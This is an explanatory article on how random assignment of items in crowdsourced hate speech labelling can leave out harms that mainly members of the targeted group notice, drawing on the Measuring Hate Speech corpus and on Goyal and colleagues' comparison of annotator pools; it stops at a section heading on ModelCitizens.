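# Random assignment of items in crowdsourced labelling and the representation of group-specific harms

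## How crowdsourced labels are collected and used

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people online to sort material into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", so that a machine learning system can learn from their answers. Projects usually assign items at random and collect only a few judgements on each. This works well enough for photographs of cats and dogs. Hate speech is harder because people sometimes judge material about their own group differently from how outsiders judge it, and a few randomly chosen labellers may include nobody from that group. Harm that mostly members of the group would notice can then be left out of the data and go undetected by any system trained on it.

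### From a comment to a trained model

A hypothetical comment under a news story makes a joke about Muslims in an airport queue, without using a slur. Some readers would not be bothered by it, and others would find it demeaning. Muslims are the comment's *targeted group*, the social group that a piece of content attacks, demeans or is about.

A research team that wants to build a toxicity filter has millions of comments but money to label perhaps ten thousand, so it has to choose which ones to label. Each piece of content it sends out for labelling is called an *item*. A random sample is representative but contains very little hate speech. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, ten thousand random tweets would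 contain about 29 hateful ones.

Most teams therefore search for posts that are likely to be hateful. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 used keywords or hashtags to select items. A keyword search would probably miss the airport joke. Instead of using word lists, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, trained several classifiers on older datasets, ran them over a large random sample of tweets, and drew items from the tweets that at least one classifier scored above a threshold. About 14% of the resulting items were hateful. Suppose the team uses a similar method and the joke is selected.

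An *annotator* is a person who labels items, and the *annotator pool* is the group a project distributes its items among. Some teams hand-pick a few students or experts. Others recruit through a platform. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) hired 917 Americans through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Outsiders often cannot find out who was in a pool. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 came with no information on annotator demographics. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 labelling tasks from language-technology papers. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90% of the tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and their training for 19%.

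Someone, or more likely software, decides which annotators label each item. In a small pool, everyone can label everything, as they did for 47 of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. With hundreds of annotators this is too expensive, so each item goes to only a few of them. The number of annotators who judge the same item is called the *labels per item*, or k. Among the surveyed datasets that split the work, most had a k of two and some went up to five. Rahman and colleagues bought three labels for each of 9,667 tweets for about $5,000, or roughly 17 cents a label. A fourth label on every tweet would have increased the cost by about a third.

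Research datasets built to study disagreement use more annotators per item. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed one dataset with about nine annotators per item and another with about 32. Ordinary projects use far fewer, so suppose that three annotators label the joke (k = 3). *Random assignment* means that the three are chosen by chance, regardless of who they are or whom the item is about.

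The three annotators read their instructions and then the joke. Sample instructions in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting labelling projects, define toxicity as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". They also tell annotators that readings will vary and ask for their personal best judgement. Other projects give annotators a rulebook that everyone is meant to apply the same way. The layout of the form also affects the labels. Kern and colleagues had the same 3,000 tweets labelled using five layouts. "Hate speech" made up 26.8% of judgements when annotators marked hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and 33.5% when they checked all their tweets for hate speech before going back through them for offensive language.

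Suppose two annotators mark the joke "not toxic" and one marks it "toxic". *Aggregation* turns their answers into a single label. Under a majority vote, the joke is labelled "not toxic" and the dissenting answer is discarded. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority, 27 that brought in extra annotators and nine that discarded disputed items. A project can also keep the proportion of annotators who chose a label. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw trained its toxicity classifier, Perspective API, this way. If three annotators in ten find a text toxic, its training label is 0.3. Voting rules and the checks that remove careless annotators can themselves change the labels.

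The last step is training, in which the team adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model then scores comments that no annotator has seen. One stray error among ten thousand labels does little damage, since such errors tend to cancel out. But when annotators err in the same direction on the same kind of item, the model learns the error as if it were part of the task.

### What the labels are used for

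Social media platforms moderate with a mix of classifiers and human reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues found that no cut-off score for the classifiers they tested caught most of the hate without also flagging a lot of text that wasn't hateful. But about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the models are useful for triage, with reviewers reading from the highest score down. Under this system, human reviewers may never see a type of comment that the model has learned to score low.

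The same kind of classifier is also used to build and evaluate chatbots. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 papers that used Jigsaw's tool, which at its peak handled 500 million requests a day and served the comment sections of publishers such as the *New York Times*. In 29 of the papers, developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. In 61, researchers used it to grade or probe the finished models' output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the two uses compound each other, because if the tool wrongly flags a community's way of speaking, filtering removes that speech from the training data and grading with the same tool cannot reveal the loss.

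Perspective API's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites falling demand for a standalone tool. Human labels will remain in use after that. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Newer safety classifiers screen both users' messages to a chatbot and its replies, and some still depend partly on human labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on Polish-language classifiers, notes that Google's ShieldGemma models were trained on a mixture of human-annotated and synthetic data.

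### Which items, which people, and who gets which

Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective API flags African-American English too often. Because Jigsaw never documented its annotation process, outsiders cannot tell whether this is due to who the annotators were, what instructions they had or which texts they saw. Apart from the instructions, there are three separate decisions in which a group's judgement can be lost.

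Three separate failures could keep Muslims from labelling the airport joke. The keyword search might miss it, in which case no choice of annotators could help. The search might find it, but the pool might contain no Muslims. Or the joke might be in the dataset and the pool might include Muslims in proportion to their share of the population, but the three people who receive the joke might all be non-Muslims. Only this last failure comes from assignment, and it is the easiest to overlook because the team can truthfully report that its pool matches the country's population. A reader may then suppose that a representative group labelled each item, which is impossible with only three annotators per item (k = 3).

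So recruiting a more diverse pool only partly solves an assignment problem. To ensure that members of the targeted group label an item, a project has to control who receives it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), for example, half of the 40,000 toxicity labels come from *in-group annotators*, who identify with the group that the item targets, and half from *out-group annotators*, who do not.

The word "random" adds to the confusion because it is used at every stage. A team may draw its items at random from a platform. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to layouts of the form. Both practices differ from the random assignment of items, and a project can use any one of the three without the others.

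### Why chance is the usual way to hand out items

The most obvious good reason to assign items at random is that it saves money, since it requires no information about the annotators or the items. Matching annotators to items requires information about both. In *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) list what matching methods use: a worker's past record, answers to test questions with known solutions, personal attributes and traces of behaviour. Someone has to collect this information, and the people who commission crowd work usually know very little about the workers. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that commercial platforms have adopted few of the many methods in the literature. Matching by targeted group requires even more information, because the project must also know which group each item is about before anyone has labelled it.

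Random assignment also stops annotators from choosing their own items. If they could choose, people paid per item would have a reason to pick short, easy ones, and some would avoid material that upsets them. Members of a targeted group might avoid attacks on their own group or seek them out to report them, and the team would not know which had happened. There is some evidence that participation is uneven when workers decide how much to label. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a labelling project on Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators gave an average of about 114 labels each, but the median was under 28, so a minority did much of the work. Participation also fell for tasks further down the list, perhaps from fatigue, and the paper proposes shuffling the order of tasks for each worker. These tasks were types of question rather than individual items, but coverage of items could be uneven in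 the same way.

The statistical reason takes a little longer to explain. Suppose that Muslim annotators label mostly comments about religion, other annotators label mostly comments about football, and the Muslim annotators use "toxic" twice as often. Are they stricter, or are comments about religion nastier? Nobody can tell, because the trait of the annotator and the content of the item vary together. Statisticians call this confounding. It helps to write the label that annotator j gives to item i as a sum:

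y_ij = m + b_i + a_j + c_ij + e_ij

Here m is the overall average, b_i is how much worse than average the item seems to people in general, and a_j is how strict the annotator usually is. c_ij is this annotator's particular reaction to this item, and e_ij is the effect of carelessness or a passing mood. Under random assignment, every annotator's items are drawn from the same pool, so the b terms average to about the same value for everyone. A gap between two groups' average labels then reflects the annotators rather than the items they were given. Maurer and colleagues use models of this general form, with a separate baseline for every annotator and every item, and argue that most earlier studies of annotator differences ignored this structure.

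Group-specific harm appears mainly in c. A Muslim annotator may be no stricter than anyone else about football insults and still react to the airport joke. Random assignment works well for detecting such reactions across a whole dataset, where thousands of in-group and out-group labels can be compared, but it does not reliably capture them on any given item. Kern and colleagues found no meaningful demographic imbalance between their five layouts, but each layout had around 180 annotators. Three annotators are too few for chance differences to even out. Random assignment is therefore a sensible design for studying annotators, but most projects aim to produce a usable label for each item.

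### Disagreement as error and as information

Whether the lone "toxic" vote on the joke was worth keeping depends on how one interprets disagreement among annotators. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace two interpretations through language technology research.

On the older view, every item has one true label, which nobody observes directly and which annotators report with some error. Dawid and Skene formalized this view in a method published in 1979. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate how often each annotator errs, and then uses those error rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who often disagrees with the rest ends up with a high estimated error rate and little influence. This is desirable for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a photograph contains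 a bicycle.

The newer view, called perspectivism, holds that questions like "is this demeaning?" may have no single correct answer. Careful annotators can disagree because they have lived different lives, and perspectivists think the dataset should record that disagreement. They keep the individual labels or train a model to predict how different people would respond.

Neither view fits every case. Some disagreement is error. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. A moderator also has to remove a comment or leave it up, however much opinions differ. Bhandari therefore ties the choice to purpose, recommending strict rules and one answer for a moderation system, and open questions and many answers for research into how people see hate. This is reasonable, but applying strict rules still requires someone who can recognise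 the harm they describe, and an outsider may miss an allusion that the rules plainly cover.

In the equation above, the dispute is over c and e, which a single label cannot distinguish. One "toxic" vote from a Muslim annotator could reflect insight or a misclick. Distinguishing the two requires many labels, since misclicks should scatter across all sorts of items, while real differences of perspective should cluster where certain kinds of annotators label certain kinds of items.

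Krippendorff's alpha is the standard measure of how far annotators agree. It is one minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others, because people then often match by luck. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the human coders gave identical answers 79% of the time, but their average alpha was only 0.585. On the older view, a low alpha suggests a problem with the annotators or the instructions, whereas a perspectivist would first ask who disagreed with whom, and about which items.

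## Measuring sensitivity to items about one's own group

To find out who disagreed with whom about which items, a researcher needs a dataset that keeps every annotator's answers and records who the annotators are and whom each item is about. One of the few such datasets is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, built at the University of California, Berkeley. Two research teams have used it to look for *in-group sensitivity*, a greater tendency to label an item harmful when it targets one's own group. Both found some, but the effects were mostly modest and varied by group, and members of several groups saw less hate than outsiders did.

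### What the corpus contains

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 English-language comments that the Berkeley team collected from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter between March and August 2019. To find enough hate speech, the team used two algorithms to estimate how hateful each comment was, then sampled heavily from those with the highest scores and those likely to support or defend a group.

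Workers in the United States labelled the comments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace. Each earned $7 for a batch of 26 comments, which took a median of 49 minutes. The team started with 11,143 annotators and removed those who answered erratically, rushed or overlooked obvious targets, leaving 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. The public release has 135,556 rows, each with one annotator's answers about one comment, though UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 7,912 annotators.

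Annotators answered ten questions about every comment, whereas many hate speech datasets hold a single yes-or-no answer from each annotator. They rated the comment's overall sentiment, how respectful it was towards the group it concerned, whether it attacked or defended that group, and whether it presented the group as inferior or superior. They also marked how far they agreed that the comment was insulting, humiliating or dehumanising, that it called for violence, and that it called for the deliberate killing of many members of the group. Each of these nine questions had five possible answers. The tenth asked whether the comment contained hate speech, with the options yes, no and unclear.

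In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) match the questions to a scale they set out in advance. The scale runs from supportive speech and counterspeech through neutral remarks to bias, hostility, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Different questions are informative at different points on the scale, because a comment can be plainly insulting without being close to a call for violence.

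Annotators also marked whom each comment was about, choosing from eight broad categories such as race, religion and gender, and then from 42 subgroups. They could choose more than one. They could also report their own race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, education, income and politics. The public data do not include annotators' disabilities or national origin, so researchers cannot use the data to check whether disabled people react differently to comments about disability.

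The annotator pool was large, but more than 80% of annotators identified as white and 99% as cisgender. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the corpus in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* and counted only 56 Muslim annotators, although Muslims were the religious group that the comments targeted most often.

### Separating the comment from the annotator

The average comment had about 3.5 annotators, too few to compare its Black and white annotators, and only a small set of comments had more than 50. On comments about Black or white people, Krippendorff's alpha for the hate speech question was 0.65 among Black annotators and 0.69 among white annotators, but these scores measure only agreement within each group, and one group could still regularly give harsher ratings than the other. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity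 via Item Response Theory*, therefore used a statistical model that combines evidence from thousands of comments.

The many-facet Rasch model is common in educational testing, where the mark on an essay depends on the essay, the question and the strictness of the examiner. The model can estimate these influences separately if enough examiners mark the same essays. The Berkeley team therefore gave annotators overlapping batches of comments.

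Suppose an annotator is choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree" for the statement that a comment is insulting. The odds of the higher answer are its probability divided by the probability of the lower one. Odds of 1 mean the two answers are equally likely, and odds of 3 mean the higher one is three times as likely. The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds because on that scale each influence adds to the total or subtracts from it.

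The starting point is the comment's hatefulness, θ. If nothing else mattered, the log-odds would equal θ, and a more hateful comment would get higher ratings on every question. But some questions set a higher bar than others. Far fewer comments call for mass killing than contain an insult, so the model subtracts δ, the difficulty of the question. Annotators also differ in how readily they give high ratings, so it subtracts α, the annotator's severity. The name is confusing in this context. A severe examiner gives low marks, and a "severe" annotator likewise gives low ratings, which here means seeing less hate. Sensitivity is severity with the sign reversed. Finally, going from "agree" to "strongly agree" may take more than going from a neutral answer to "agree", so the model subtracts τ, the difficulty of that particular step. For comment i, question q, annotator j and answer k, this gives:

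log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_q − α_j − τ_k

For example, suppose θ is 1.2, δ is 0.2, α is 0.5 and τ is 0.5. The log-odds are 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the odds are e^0 = 1 and the annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. If this annotator is 0.35 less severe when a comment is about Black people, the log-odds rise to 0.35 and the odds to e^0.35, or about 1.42. Dividing the new odds by the old gives an *odds ratio* of about 1.42.

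A 42% increase in the odds of the higher answer is a smaller percentage increase in its probability. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the probability of the higher one would rise from 50% to about 59%. If it had started at 10%, it would rise to about 14%.

In this basic form, the model gives each annotator a single severity for all comments. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the model does not need annotators to agree, as long as each of them is consistent. But it has no term for an annotator's reaction to comments about her own group, which was part of c in the earlier equation for annotators' labels. The hate score in the public release comes from this basic model, so it corrects for an annotator's general strictness but cannot recover a harm that mainly one group notices.

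Sachdeva and colleagues therefore added an interaction term, β_jm, which adjusts the severity of annotator j for comments that target group m:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_i − δ_q − α_j − τ_k + β_jm

A positive β_jm means that the annotator rates comments about group m as more hateful than his or her usual strictness would predict. Another version replaces β_jm with μ_lm, where l is the annotator's group. When l and m are the same group, μ_lm measures in-group sensitivity for the group as a whole.

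### Comments about Black people and white people

The most detailed results concern comments about Black people and white people, the two racial groups with the most data. Sachdeva and colleagues began with a method that needs no interaction term. They fitted the basic model separately to 19,686 annotations of Black-targeting comments and 7,333 annotations of white-targeting comments. This gave two severities for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds. An annotator's *lean* is their severity on white-targeting comments minus their severity on Black-targeting comments. A positive lean means greater sensitivity to comments about Black people.

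The median lean was 0.35 among Black annotators and −0.03 among white annotators (odds ratios of 1.42 and 0.97). A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups had the same median (p = 0.00013). One sentence in the paper describes both groups as "more lenient" towards comments about themselves, but the paper's estimates, figures and conclusions all indicate the opposite.

The model cannot establish whether white annotators, whose median was −0.03, were even-handed. If every white-targeting comment were a little more hateful than estimated, and every annotator a little more severe towards such comments, the two changes would cancel out and the predicted ratings would stay the same. An annotator's lean can therefore be measured only relative to other annotators, most of whom were white. The difference of 0.38 between the two medians, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.46,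 is the firmer result. For similar reasons, controlling for a comment's hatefulness in this corpus means controlling for its hatefulness as a mostly white pool of annotators saw it.

Leans varied widely within both groups, and many people leaned the opposite way from others of their own race. Some of that variation must be noise, because these annotators had rated an average of at most about six of the relevant comments.

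When the team fitted the model with β instead, most of the individual terms were too small to distinguish from zero. Still, a larger share of Black annotators than of white annotators were more sensitive to Black-targeting comments, and the reverse was true of white-targeting comments. The leans from the two methods correlated at 0.77. This is reassuring about the method but not independent confirmation, because both sets of estimates come from the same ratings.

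Annotators' sensitivity to Black-targeting comments, relative to white-targeting ones, also varied with traits other than race. It was higher among liberals than conservatives, non-religious annotators than Christians, women than men, and queer annotators than straight ones. It did not vary significantly with income or education. Being Black was only weakly correlated with being liberal, non-religious, female or queer in this pool (below 0.1 in each case), so these traits were not just proxies for race.

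The annotator traits that mattered also depended on which group the comments were about. When the team compared comments about women with comments about men, annotators' leans differed by gender and sexual orientation but not by race. If the Black annotators had simply been more alert to attacks on any disadvantaged group, race would probably have made a difference there too.

### Eight racial groups

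For smaller groups, Sachdeva and colleagues used the group-level term μ. They fitted it to 55,603 annotations of comments about any racial group, using the same eight groups for annotators and targets. In most groups, the odds ratio for comments about the annotators' own group was above 1. The table shows how strong the evidence was for each group and how many annotators Giorgi and colleagues counted in the public data. Annotators could choose more than one race.

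| Racial group | Annotators | Own-group effect |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6,373 | Significant (p = 0.0001) |
| Black | 791 | Significant (p = 0.0007) |
| Latinx | 560 | Not significant |
| Asian | 552 | Significant (p = 0.022) |
| Native American | 154 | Not significant |
| Other | 80 | Not significant |
| Middle Eastern | 51 | Significant (p = 0.021) |
| Pacific Islander | 28 | Not significant |

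I would not lean on the Asian and Middle Eastern results.

Running eight tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. Only the white and Black results would pass a standard correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Middle Eastern result is also based on about 51 people. The corpus has about as many Latinx annotators as Asian ones, so small numbers do not explain the Latinx result. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that Latinx annotators may differ among themselves in how they react to comments about Latinx people.

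White annotators also showed in-group sensitivity, so the effect is not limited to minorities. But in a pool that is more than 80% white, random assignment will rarely give a comment about white people only to non-white annotators.

### A simpler comparison across more identities

Giorgi and colleagues looked for in-group sensitivity across age, gender, race, religion and sexuality. They also tested whether language models can imitate annotators from particular groups. For the human annotators, they used only the hate speech question. On comments that targeted a given group, they compared the labels from annotators in that group with everyone else's.

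The comparison works by pairing each in-group label with each out-group label on the same comment. Let O be the number of pairs in which the in-group annotator gave the more hateful label, U the number in which the in-group annotator gave the less hateful one, and N the total number of pairs. The two main measures are then:

intensity = (O − U) / (O + U)

prevalence = (O + U) / N

Intensity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how one-sided the disagreements are. Prevalence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how common they are. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs match, the in-group label is more hateful in 20, and it is less hateful in 10. Intensity is 10/30, or 0.33, and prevalence is 0.30. Multiplying them gives 0.10, the in-group's net surplus of harsher labels as a share of all pairs. A high intensity can mean little by itself, because if two pairs in 100 differ and the in-group label is more hateful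 in both, intensity is at its maximum of 1.

Giorgi and colleagues found significant differences for 16 of the 29 identities they tested. In-group annotators saw more hate than outsiders did for ten of these identities and less for six. Most differences were mild, with an intensity between −0.25 and 0.25. The largest was between transgender annotators and outsiders on comments about transgender people, where disagreements were one-sided and common, with a prevalence above 0.4. Differences were also considerable for older people and Mormons.

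The ten-to-six split is weak evidence of a general tendency. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each difference, ten or more of the 16 would have been "more hate" about 23% of the time. The team also counted results as significant at p < 0.1, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. They applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, but fewer than 16 differences might have been significant at 0.05.

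Pairing in-group with out-group labels gives some comments far more weight than others. A comment with two in-group and three out-group labels produces six pairs, whereas one with ten in-group and a hundred out-group labels produces a thousand. A few heavily labelled comments could therefore dominate the result for a small group. The most striking result is for transgender annotators, but it is among the least secure because they made up only about 1% of the annotators, fewer than a hundred people.

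Unlike the Rasch model, this method does not adjust for an annotator's general strictness. Older annotators tended to see more hate than younger ones, whichever group a comment targeted. A difference between older and younger annotators on comments about older people may therefore have little to do with which group the comments target.

The team also compared annotators of every identity on comments about every target, and found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations. For example, transgender women saw more hate in comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than other annotators did. Like the liberal and queer annotators in the Rasch analysis, they were sensitive to attacks on groups other than the one they were classified under.

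### "Sensitivity" or "bias"

Giorgi and colleagues call these differences biases, and say that a group "overestimates" or "underestimates" hate. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because in statistics it implies a departure from the true value and, like the perspectivists, they doubt that ratings of hatefulness have one. If Black annotators rate a comment as more humiliating than white annotators do, we cannot tell from the ratings alone which group is wrong, or whether either is.

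The two papers are more similar than their terms suggest. Giorgi and colleagues also say that they have no correct labels to compare against, and that some in-group "overestimations" may be genuine insights that outsiders missed. Their measure only compares one group's labels with the other's, so if they had treated the outsiders as the group under study, the same pairs of labels would have shown outsiders underestimating hate.

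Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that the term "sensitivity" has its own problem, because it can suggest that people are oversensitive. They welcome sensitivity when it helps protect marginalised groups and reject it when it reinforces white supremacy. Drawing that distinction requires a moral and political judgement, which the Rasch model does not provide. A positive μ for white annotators does not show whether they noticed real hostility or took offence at criticism of racism.

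### Why annotators might react differently

Researchers cannot randomly assign annotators' race, so the corpus can show that race and ratings are associated after the model adjusts for the comment, the question and the annotator's general strictness, but it cannot show why. The papers suggest several explanations.

One possible explanation is knowledge of coded language. Sachdeva and colleagues note that some comments in their corpus use dog whistles, phrases whose hostile meaning is clear only to people who know the code. Members of the targeted group may be more likely to know it. They may also recognise when a speaker is using a reclaimed slur affectionately, and so see *less* hate than an outsider does. If this explanation is right, group members should see more hate than outsiders in some comments and less in others, with the differences concentrated in comments whose meaning is not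 obvious.

If coded language is important, the Rasch estimates may be too low. The analysis relies on annotators to identify whom a comment targets, and an outsider who misses the code may not mark the group as a target. Some of the comments on which insiders and outsiders differ most could then be missing from the analysis. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a comment targeted people by race (alpha of 0.67) or religion (0.80), but much less on age (0.34).

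Lived experience could instead explain the gap. Two people may understand an insult equally well, but the one who has heard it shouted in the street may find it more threatening. If so, the gap should persist even for explicit insults that everyone understands. Neither team tested these predictions. An experiment could do so by explaining the coded terms to a random half of the outsiders and checking whether their ratings moved towards the in-group's.

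Annotators' opinions of the targeted group may matter too. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, recruited 1,228 American adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on whether they understood the task. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers averaged the first three ratings into a warmth score and used the fourth to measure perceived competence. Participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every post.

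Participants applied the hate speech label more often to posts about groups they considered competent. Each additional point on the eight-point competence scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, which compounds to about 23% from the bottom of the scale to the top. Each point was also associated with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth was not significantly associated with hate labels or disagreement. Davani and colleagues suggest that annotators may ignore attacks on groups they regard as incompetent, but they did not compare members of the groups with outsiders. If people tend to rate their own group as more competent, group membership could explain part of the association.

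A second analysis in the same paper, of 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators, found the opposite pattern. Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence in Wikipedia text, rather than by asking the annotators for their opinions. Posts that mentioned groups with *low* competence scores were more likely to have a majority label of hate speech. The paper offers two possible reasons. One is the annotators themselves, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, and whose training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. The other is that the groups with low scores may have attracted more hate on Gab. The first study avoids this second problem because all its participants judged the same posts.

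How a labelling project should respond to this difference in sensitivity depends on what causes the difference. Sachdeva and colleagues would rather projects train majority-group annotators to be as sensitive as the groups under attack than give minority annotators all the comments that attack their own group. Training could plausibly teach outsiders what a dog whistle means, but it is less clear that it could replace the experience of having been a target or change a low opinion of the targeted group.

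## Comparing the targeted group and outsiders on the same items

In the Berkeley corpus, the evidence for in-group sensitivity comes from averages over thousands of comments, because most comments had only a few annotators. These averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual comments. Suppose that members of a group and outsiders label the same 100 posts, and each side calls 40 of them toxic. They may have chosen the same 40, or they may have agreed on only 20 and each chosen 20 more that the other side found harmless. The averages are the same in both cases, so a project needs labels from both sides on every item to tell them apart.

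*ModelCitizens*, which has equal numbers of in-group and out-group labels, supplies two terms for these disagreements. *Missed harm* is harm that in-group annotators see in an item and out-group annotators do not, and *amplified harm* is the reverse. If the two sides agree on only 20 posts in the example above, both rates are 20%. Comparing averages would show no difference, because it reveals only the gap between the two rates. The terms imply that the in-group is right about what is harmful, but the counts do not depend on who is right.

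### Three pools and 25,500 comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues carried out an early comparison of this kind at Google and Jigsaw. They used three pools of annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control pool of Americans who were neither. Nobody belonged to more than one pool.

A contractor recruited English speakers aged 18 to 35. Candidates answered 50 screening questions about toxicity and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The contractor then picked the highest scorers from those who got at least 75%. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test to avoid teaching candidates a "right" answer. Even so, a test with an answer key favours people who already see toxicity much as the researchers do, which may have made the pools more alike than the populations they came from.

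The comments came from Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments from a defunct news commenting platform. The team sampled 8,500 that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mentioned neither. They used Perspective API to limit likely toxic comments to 30% of the sample, because reading attacks on one's own group is unpleasant. Five annotators from each pool labelled every comment. They rated toxicity on a four-point scale from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic") and answered separate questions about identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

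On average, the pools barely differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 1.04 times the control pool's, which would raise a 50% probability to about 51%. The African American pool's odds were 1.01 times the control pool's, too close to 1 to count as a difference. For identity attacks, the odds ratios were 1.10 for the LGBTQ pool and 1.06 for the African American pool. The African American pool was slightly less likely than the control pool to see insults.

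These figures are weak evidence about in-group sensitivity because they cover all 25,500 comments, about two-thirds of which were not about the annotators' own group. The analysis also didn't include individual baselines for annotators, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published intervals.

Comparing individual comments is more informative. The average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools did so on 12.5%. The differences ran in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages.

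The differences did not cancel out completely. In 7.2% of comments, the African American and control pools' averages were at least a point apart and the control pool's was on the toxic side of the scale, while in only 4.5% they were that far apart with the African American pool's on the toxic side. When the LGBTQ pool was compared with the control pool, the figures were 6.6% for the control pool and 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool. (The paper does not state the base for these percentages, but they make sense only as shares of all comments, because two averages on a scale that stops at 1 cannot be a point apart unless one of them is zero or lower.) Although the LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely to call comments toxic overall, the control pool was more often the harsher one in large disagreements.

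Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly. The team had chosen two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so the 71% is only slightly higher than the share in the whole sample. The 49% is well below that share, which means that exact matches were more common when neither group was the subject.

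### What the pools disagreed about

The team examined 100 of the comments with the largest differences, and one researcher sorted them by theme and found that many were political. The published examples suggest that outsiders can miss hostility when it is oblique or calmly worded. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all five LGBTQ annotators called it toxic, while none of the control annotators did. The African American and control pools split the same way over a comment that remarked, with mock innocence, that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white.

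In other examples, the control annotators flagged comments that the targeted group did not. One commenter wrote sarcastically that people would call a man who had shot two police officers mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control annotators called this toxic, but no African American annotator did. Four of the five control annotators also flagged a comment by someone who said they feared for the gay members of their family, and no LGBTQ annotator did. In both cases, the control annotators may have reacted to the subject and overlooked which side the writer was on.

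These are hand-picked illustrations, and looking at the most extreme comments out of 25,500 tends to turn up flukes. If ten annotators are each equally likely to label a comment either way, two panels of five will give opposite unanimous labels about once in 500 times. But the coded-language explanation does predict disagreements in both directions. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how annotators draw on their own experience, relies on a similar idea. It uses only posts that someone with experience of the targeted group might plausibly take to *mean* something different, and excludes those that such a person would merely find more upsetting.

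### Models trained on each pool's labels

Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of the language model BERT, one on each pool's labels. They scored the copies by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of targeted tests for hate speech detectors, the model trained on LGBTQ labels did best (0.79), followed by the control model (0.75) and the African American one (0.71). On the Civil Comments test data, the African American model did best (0.91), followed by the control model (0.90) and the LGBTQ one (0.87). No model did best on both tests, and the tests could not have shown which pool produced the best model, because their own labels did not come from members of the groups concerned.

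The models also differed in how well they separated harmless comments containing an identity term from toxic comments without it. Compared with the control model, the model trained on LGBTQ labels did better when the term was "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The model trained on African American labels did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". These differences are a reason not to treat minority annotators as interchangeable, for example by recruiting African Americans when a project needs LGBTQ people's judgement.

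Individual scores show that the pools' disagreements carried over into the models. One comment supported "the LGBT cause" and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control model scored it 0.52, while the LGBTQ model scored it 0.12. A moderation system with a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged the comment if it used the control model, but not if it used the LGBTQ model.

### Eight groups in ModelCitizens

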